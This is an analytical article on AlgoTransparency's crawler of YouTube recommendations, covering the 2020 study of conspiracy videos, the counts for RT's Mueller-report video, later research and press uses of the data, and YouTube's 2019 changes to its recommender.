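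The point about equal counting is fair, because people are more likely to notice the first suggestion than the twentieth, and autoplay starts only one video. AlgoTransparency's counts therefore describe what YouTube offered and don't estimate what people watched. The claim about reproducing the results can't be assessed, because YouTube gave no details of what it had tried.

### Conspiracy videos beside the news

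Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected the best of the four datasets from news and information channels for *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid worked at Berkeley, and Farid also advises AlgoTransparency, so the study is not an outside check on the project.

To choose the seeds, they began with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels and collected the 20 recommendations beside each channel's latest video. They added the channel that was recommended most often, and repeated the process until they had 12,000 channels. A clustering program then identified a group of 1,103 news and information channels, and they added 43 more by hand. Some of these 1,146 channels later closed or stopped posting, which left 1,080 at the end.

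Every day, the crawler opened the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 recommendations. It didn't follow those recommendations any further, so this dataset doesn't drift from its starting point as deep crawls do. The researchers kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, so the data could miss conspiracy videos that YouTube recommended only occasionally.

#### How the classifier worked

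No one could watch all these videos, so the researchers trained a program to recognise conspiracy theories. They gave it 542 conspiracy videos, taken at first from a book and from forums on Reddit and 4chan, and 568 other videos. They chose conspiracy videos whose main thesis explained events as secret plots by powerful people, contradicted the scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and could not be disproved.

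The classifier has four parts. One analyzes the transcript, another the title, description and tags, and a third up to 200 of the top comments. The fourth uses automated ratings of the comments for qualities such as toxicity and incoherence. A final step combines the results into an estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the video is conspiratorial. The two comment-based parts carry 64% of the weight, so the classifier relies more on how viewers responded than on what anyone said in the video. This helps explain why it sometimes mistook a video debunking a conspiracy theory for one promoting it.

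The researchers tested the classifier on 340 new videos that they had labelled by hand. At a threshold of 0.5, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial (its precision), and it found 86% of the conspiratorial videos (its recall). These figures probably don't apply exactly to YouTube, because the researchers had spread the test videos evenly across the range of scores. Low scores are much more common among real recommendations, so the classifier would probably miss a larger share of the conspiratorial videos there.

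The more relevant result for the study is that the scores worked as probabilities. About 70% of the videos with a score of 0.7 were conspiratorial, for example. This allowed the researchers to discount their count for expected errors. In symbols, the raw frequency is

R = Σ nᵢpᵢ / N

where nᵢ is the number of times YouTube recommended video i, pᵢ is the video's score and N is the total number of recommendations. The sum includes only videos that score above 0.5. If YouTube recommended a video 100 times and its score is 0.75, it counts as 75 conspiratorial recommendations. A video with a score of 0.4 counts as none, which is one reason the researchers regard their estimates as conservative.

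The weighted frequency also accounts for how many people had watched the video each recommendation appeared beside. Suppose two news videos have 20 recommendations each. One has a million views and no conspiratorial recommendations, while the other has 10,000 views and ten recommendations that are certain to be conspiratorial. The raw frequency is 25%, because ten of the 40 recommendations are conspiratorial. The weighted frequency is about 0.5%, because the second video has only about 1% of the views.

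#### What the measures showed

At the end of 2018, the raw frequency peaked at almost 10% and the weighted frequency at 6%. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer such videos. The raw frequency began to fall consistently in April and briefly reached 3% in early June. News Literacy Project's *YouTube's efforts to restrain conspiracy theories have mixed results* dates the steady decline from January, but Faddoul and colleagues say it began more than two months after the announcement.

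The weighted frequency reached its lowest point in May 2019 and then rose. By the end of the study, it was only 40% below its level when YouTube made its announcement. TechNewsWorld's *Study* reported the 40% figure without mentioning that it refers to the weighted measure. If the January level was still close to the 6% peak, the final level was around 3.6%.

Changes in which channels YouTube recommended help explain the rebound. Before April 2019, ten channels, including David Icke's, accounted for more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations. Their share then fell below 0.5%, while that of five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with ordinary ones. Many of the larger channels could also draw viewers from mainstream news, which counts for more in the weighted measure.

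The subjects of the recommended conspiracy videos changed too. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for videos promoting a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11 conspiracy theories, the three examples YouTube had named in its announcement. This doesn't show that the 90% in Chaslot's earlier flat-earth crawl had fallen, because their crawl started from news channels and was much less likely to reach flat-earth videos. They also found no conspiratorial recommendations about the coronavirus, though their data ended in February 2020.

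YouTube recommended conspiracy videos on other subjects more often. Videos about prophecies and religious cults received 19.1% of the conspiratorial recommendations, and political conspiracy theories such as QAnon received 12.6%. The largest group concerned alternative science and history, including claims that the pyramids are evidence of a lost high technology. YouTube treated individual videos and channels differently, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. It recommended "Could Emmanuel Macron be the Antichrist?" 764 times in the study's data for December 2018 and January 2019, then abruptly stopped. But its recommendations of the televangelist Perry Stone, who preaches that world leaders worship the devil, rose steadily to nearly 8,000.

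#### How far to trust the trend

YouTube's spokesman, Farshad Shadloo, objected that the study used logged-out recommendations and a subjective list of channels that did not represent what was popular on the site. The researchers replied that they had chosen the most popular and most recommended news-related channels. A program compiled most of their list, but YouTube was right that it didn't represent the whole site. The 10% is a share of the leading recommendations beside news and information videos, and would probably be lower if the list had included music and gaming.

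Neither objection weakens the trend much, because the method stayed nearly the same throughout. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the study for the New York Times, also considered it valid to track the rate of logged-out recommendations over time, but said the study could not support conclusions about the effect on users. His endorsement is notable because he had criticised a similar study for using logged-out data to conclude that YouTube hardly radicalised anyone.

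The researchers acknowledged most of these limits. They noted that labelling conspiracy theories is partly subjective, that their channels were a small subset of YouTube, and that personalised recommendations might not have changed at the same pace. They also missed videos that had comments disabled or that disappeared before they could analyse them, both of which are more common among conspiracy videos. If YouTube or their owners began deleting such videos faster during 2019, part of the measured decline would be due to those deletions and not to a change in the recommender.

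The monitor kept running after the study. In the weeks before the 2020 American election, Chaslot found that YouTube was recommending far fewer fringe channels alongside news videos than in 2016, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *YouTube cut down misinformation — then it boosted Fox News* (2020). Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* cites AlgoTransparency data in which Fox News received nearly 4.4% of recommendations on 15 September 2021, three times as many as the next channel. That share can only be of the recommendations the monitor collected, although the report describes them as all those "on the platform".

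### Released code and data

The search-based crawler is public in pnbt's GitHub repository, *Exploring YouTube recommendations*. It takes one or more queries and prints the 50 most recommended videos. The repository's example uses the queries "global warming", "vaccines" and "nasa", with four search results, a branching factor of 4 and a depth of 4, which allows at most 340 videos per query. The crawl can also start from the most viewed videos for a query instead of the usual search results. This could change the outcome considerably, so anyone comparing two crawls needs to know which starting point each one used.

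For the 2020 study, Faddoul and colleagues released the list of seed channels, the training set and every recommended video that scored above 0.5. *YouNICon* (2023), a collection of conspiracy videos, lists the training set among the existing datasets for detecting them. Outsiders can use the released files to look for videos that the classifier wrongly flagged, or to train a different classifier on the same examples. To find the conspiracy videos it missed or recalculate the percentages, they would also need the recommendations that scored below 0.5, which the 2020 paper does not mention releasing.

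## How did others use its work, and did YouTube change because of it?

AlgoTransparency reached the public mainly through journalists. Its biggest story after the 2016 election data was about Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in that election. Eight days after the report came out on 18 April 2019, the Washington Post reported that YouTube had recommended RT's coverage of it "hundreds of thousands of times" to people looking for information on the report. Information Professionals Association's *Selected Washington Post Articles* (2019) reproduces the story's opening.

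### The RT video and its 400,000 recommendations

The video was an episode of *On Contact*, an RT talk show. Truthdig's *The ‘Russiagate’ Conspiracy Theorists Just Can’t Let Go* describes the episode, in which the host, Chris Hedges, and his guest, Aaron Maté of The Nation, argued that the American press had misled people about Trump and Russia. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, summarised the Post's numbers. YouTube had recommended the video, which had about 64,000 views, more than 400,000 times. The recommendations came from at least 236 of the roughly 1,000 channels that AlgoTransparency checked every day. These ranged from major news companies to fringe websites.

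The crawler can't have counted 400,000 recommendations. Faddoul and colleagues write that it opened one video per channel per day, so in a week it could have recorded the RT video at most 7,000 times across 1,000 channels, or about 1,650 times across 236 channels.

AlgoTransparency doesn't seem to have published a definition of the total, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that it counted each recommendation once for every view of the video it appeared beside. If a news clip had 2,000 views and the RT video was in its Up next list, the clip would add 2,000 to the total. The 400,000 works out at about 1,700 per channel, and a popular news channel can easily get that many views in a day. AlgoTransparency also said that the number for all YouTube channels was probably far higher, which suggests that the 400,000 covered only the channels it monitored.

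If this is right, the figure estimates how many times people could have seen the suggestion. It assumes that they all got the same list as a logged-out visitor, and it includes people who never looked at the list. Chaslot gave a higher total, "more than half a million", in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *YouTube Gamed Into Recommending Russian Propaganda on Mueller Report* (2019). In February 2018, he had tweeted a much larger figure, saying that the algorithm he had worked on had recommended the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's videos more than 15 billion times. Mediaite put the claim in the headline of *Ex-Google Engineer* before hearing back from him.

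The comparison with other videos about the Mueller report matters more than the total. *‘Death by algorithm’*, RT's own article on the affair, states that the Post also reported more than five million recommendations for Stephen Colbert's *Late Show*. It adds that the Post had to correct an early version of the story, which wrongly said that YouTube recommended RT's analysis more often than other networks' coverage. RT had an obvious interest in playing the story down, but Chaslot later acknowledged to TNW that RT's total was not the highest. The number of channels that led to the video was still unusual.

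Some of the coverage got even that wrong. The Mac Observer's *YouTube Recommended Russian Site to Analyze Mueller Report* wrote that 236 of the 1,000 channels YouTube recommended "were the RT video". Other accounts added a cause. Daring Fireball's headline said someone was gaming YouTube, and EU vs Disinfo said RT had exploited the algorithm. Chaslot told TNW that nobody really understood why it had happened. The data can't show the cause, because the crawler would have recorded the same recommendations whether fake accounts had promoted the video or ordinary viewers of American news had liked it. DFRLab's *YouTube’s Kremlin Disinformation Problem*, a separate investigation, found that RT was also the top recommended source on chemical weapons at Douma in Syria, so the Mueller report was not the only subject on which YouTube recommended RT heavily.

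YouTube replied that it could not reproduce the results and that the tool did not accurately reflect how its recommendations worked or how people used the site. Google told TNW that recommendations were based on surveys, likes, dislikes and shares. That explains how YouTube chooses recommendations but doesn't address AlgoTransparency's findings about which ones it had shown. YouTube could have answered by publishing the number of times it had recommended the video, as Chaslot had asked. According to Columbia Journalism Review, YouTube also maintained that its internal data contradicted other researchers' findings, then declined to give the New York Times that data.

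Chaslot also defended his method by telling TNW about a Google engineer's talk on correcting biases in YouTube. One of the engineer's examples, he said, was a video AlgoTransparency had already flagged. This suggests that the crawler could find real problems, but one video is weak evidence for the method as a whole.

The RT case is now harder to investigate because YouTube deleted the whole *On Contact* archive in March 2022, as Democracy Now! reported in *YouTube Deletes Entire Archive of Chris Hedges’s RT Show “On Contact”* (2022).

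### Other uses in the press

HuffPost used the data more cautiously in late 2018, for an article on the year's wildest conspiracy theories. It reported that YouTube was still recommending several videos about that autumn's California wildfires, including one with 1.3 million views that suggested the government had started fires with invisible lasers. A crawler's list is good evidence that YouTube was recommending such videos, and the article didn't need an estimate of how many people had seen them.

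By November 2020, Fox News had gained as fringe channels declined, according to a New York Times analysis based on the project's data. AlgoTransparency summarised the analysis as showing that YouTube still tended to promote polarising content over content that might reconcile people.

In October 2021, Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube’s Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers* used AlgoTransparency's figures to support its own experiment. It cited Fox News's share of recommendations as 4.4% and MSNBC's as less than 1%. Tech Transparency Project created new accounts, used them to watch either Fox News or MSNBC, and then followed 100 recommendations on each. The Fox account was recommended Fox videos 90 times out of 100. The MSNBC account was recommended MSNBC videos 14 times in the first 20, but Fox videos 46 times in the remaining 80.

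The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because the accounts had a viewing history and AlgoTransparency's crawler didn't. Neither can show why Fox did so well. Tech Transparency Project acknowledges that Fox may simply have had more viewers on YouTube. It also overstates the 2020 conspiracy study by claiming that Fox News "almost always" filled the gap when YouTube stopped recommending people like Alex Jones. The study found that Fox was one of five channels whose share of conspiratorial recommendations rose.

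### Researchers who ran the code

In 2019, Alfano and colleagues took up AlgoTransparency's invitation to run its crawler with other searches, to find out whether ordinary interests could lead to conspiracy theories. They were motivated by the case of Buckey Wolfe, an American who killed his brother in January 2019, saying he thought his brother was a lizard. Over several years, the videos Wolfe liked on YouTube had shifted from music to martial arts, fitness and weapons, and later to far-right politics and conspiracy theories.

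The researchers chose six topics, including "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro. For each topic, three people watched the 100 most recommended videos. They rated a video 1 if it contained no conspiracy theory, 2 if it claimed that powerful forces influence the subject, and 3 if it also claimed that those forces distort the evidence. The table shows the share of videos rated 2 or 3, excluding those no longer on YouTube.

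| Topic | Rated conspiratorial | Average length of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gurus | 47.5% | 57 minutes |
| Natural foods | 11.5% | 21 minutes |
| Firearms | 9.6% | 20 minutes |
| Fitness | 7.2% | 23 minutes |
| Martial arts | 3.4% | 15 minutes |
| Tiny houses | 3.0% | 27 minutes |

The scale probably inflates the striking result for gurus. Many people who discuss politics say that powerful forces influence it, often correctly, and an hour-long interview gives them plenty of time to say it. One remark about lobbyists could be enough for a score of 2. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the tiny-house videos were the second longest and had the lowest share. The raters also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.445, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

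Before collecting the data, Alfano and colleagues predicted that gurus and firearms would tie for first place. They describe the prediction as "largely borne out" because the rest of the order was nearly right. But the share for gurus was five times the share for firearms, so the most important part of the prediction was wrong.

It is also unclear how much the recommender contributed to this. In all but one topic, the severe conspiracy videos first appeared in the search results, before the crawler had followed any recommendations. The natural-foods crawl also strayed far from food. Its most recommended videos included a documentary about the pyramids and a video about interstellar travel, so the 11.5% partly measures where a five-layer crawl ends up. The researchers had no neutral baseline, and they claim only to have shown that a path from these topics to conspiracy theories exists. They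 leave the question of how many people follow that path to later research.

Cockcroft (2020), in *UP NEXT*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, adapted the method of the Guardian's investigation into the 2016 American election, which used Chaslot's data, to study the 2019 Canadian federal election. He collected recommendations about three party leaders and found a bias towards the Conservative, Andrew Scheer, and against the Liberal prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The abstract describes his program only as "open-source software". It was probably Chaslot's crawler or a version of it, but that is a guess based on the similar method.

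Cockcroft also concluded that audiences could influence the recommender, which fits YouTube's explanation of the 2016 results. The bias towards Scheer may therefore mean only that his supporters were more active on YouTube than Trudeau's.

### Lawmakers and access to data

AlgoTransparency says its analysis of conspiracy videos was "a central argument" in testimony to the US Congress titled "A Country in Crisis". It also says that Congress cited its work in a January 2021 letter to the heads of Google and YouTube, and that the European Commission consulted it while drafting the Digital Services Act and its companion law, the Digital Markets Act.

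All three claims are plausible, but the only evidence for them here is the project's own page, and its wording probably exaggerates them. "A Country in Crisis" was the title of a House hearing in June 2020. Hany Farid, who co-wrote the conspiracy study and advises AlgoTransparency, testified there. If the claim refers to his testimony, it shows that the work reached Congress, but not that anyone independent had endorsed it. A letter to two chief executives would normally come from some members of Congress, not Congress as a whole. The Commission also invited comments on the Digital Services Act from anyone, so being "consulted" could mean a private meeting or an online form.

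The law that resulted gives researchers a right Chaslot never had. Under Article 40, researchers at a research organisation can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data, if they are studying risks to the public in the European Union. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A separate provision, also open to researchers at non-profit organisations, covers data that is already public on a platform.

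The number of times YouTube recommended a video is not public, so it falls under the stricter procedure. A university team studying an election could request it. AlgoTransparency would probably need an academic partner, since it is a small campaigning project and not a research institution. A request may not produce data in a useful form. A crawler can still collect recommendations without anyone's approval.

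### YouTube's 2019 changes

YouTube began recommending less borderline content in January 2019. According to WIRED's *YouTube’s Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, YouTube's engineers made more than 30 refinements to the new system over the following months. In June, YouTube said people were spending 50% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended. By December the reduction was 70%.

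Human evaluators in many countries use YouTube's public guidelines to check whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Machine-learning models then apply the evaluators' consensus to the rest of the site. YouTube doesn't proactively recommend borderline videos except to a channel's subscribers. AlgoTransparency's monitor crawled the site without an account, so it was well placed to detect the change but could not record what YouTube still recommended to subscribers.

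The 70% figure is hard to check because, as WIRED notes, YouTube won't release the data behind it. It applies to American watch time from recommendations for channels people didn't subscribe to. Faddoul and colleagues considered it mostly consistent with their own count, although their view-weighted measure had fallen by only 40%. The two figures don't have to match. If YouTube halved its recommendations of borderline videos and moved the rest down the list, so that people clicked on them 40% less often, watch time would fall by 70%.

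YouTube also gave only the size of the reduction, not the starting level. A later YouTube document sets a target of keeping views of borderline videos from such recommendations below 0.5%. The European policy institute interface reads this as a share of all views on the site and warns that an average can hide heavy exposure within a small group. People watch a billion hours of YouTube a day, so 0.5% of viewing time would be five million hours a day.

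ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, found evidence of that kind of concentration. People with high racial resentment accounted for more than 90% of views of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, ADL's milder category. YouTube also often recommended these channels to participants who were watching one of them. So YouTube could have greatly reduced its recommendations of this material to everyone else without changing much for the people most interested in it.

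### Does AlgoTransparency deserve credit?

In its record of its impact, AlgoTransparency says, "We prompted YouTube to change their algorithm". Further down the same page, it calls the changes "the result of a large concerted effort by journalists, academics, and NGOs", which is easier to believe.

The RT story, the study by Alfano and colleagues and the published analysis of conspiracy videos all came after YouTube's January 2019 announcement, so they could not have caused it. The 2016 election data, the early results on the flat earth and climate change, and the 2018 press coverage came earlier and could have contributed. Chaslot had been publicising flat-earth recommendations since at least April 2017, and YouTube named flat-earth videos in its announcement. This fits the project's claim, but others had also written about flat-earth videos by then.

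YouTube was under pressure from several sources. HuffPost traces YouTube's reckoning with conspiracy theories to 2016, when an armed man went to a Washington pizzeria after watching a video that accused the restaurant of trafficking children. In February 2018, a video calling a survivor of the Parkland shooting a paid actor reached the top of YouTube's trending page. The researcher Jonathan Albright started from 256 videos about such "crisis actors" and followed the recommendations to almost 9,000 conspiracy videos. The Markup lists other critics, including Zeynep Tufekci, who called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer" in the New York Times in March 2018. Chaslot added to this pressure by contributing to a Wall Street Journal investigation that year.

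People inside the company may also have mattered. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Bloomberg reported in 2019 that YouTube had known about the problems with its recommendations for some time. YouTube also says it began using recommendations to limit low-quality content in 2011. If YouTube had known about the problems for years, outside pressure is a more plausible reason that it finally acted, but this doesn't show whose pressure it was.

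Chaslot himself told EU DisinfoLab that YouTube had made 30 changes to its algorithm to deal with "the exact issues" he had been describing. Its profile of him says he meant measures against terrorist content in 2017, and that YouTube did nothing about the flat-earth videos he had raised. But the number matches YouTube's 2019 changes, which did cover flat-earth videos, so the profile has probably confused the two.

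Two later YouTube bans in the project's timeline have other explanations. The first is the ban of David Icke, which the timeline lists soon after the project's 2020 study found that he was a leading source of conspiratorial recommendations. YouTube banned him in May 2020 for spreading misinformation about Covid-19, a subject on which the study had found no conspiratorial recommendations. The second is the ban on new voter-fraud videos, which the timeline lists just after Chaslot's tweet about such videos. YouTube announced that ban in December 2020, the day after the deadline for states to settle disputes over the presidential election.

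YouTube has since dropped the rules behind some of these bans. In September 2025, it told the chair of the House Judiciary Committee that creators it had removed under its old Covid-19 and election policies could apply to return, according to The Hill, quoted in Slashdot's *YouTube Reinstating Creators Banned For COVID-19, Election Content*. Those policies governed which videos and channels could stay on the site, so dropping them doesn't mean YouTube has gone back to recommending borderline content as it did in 2018.
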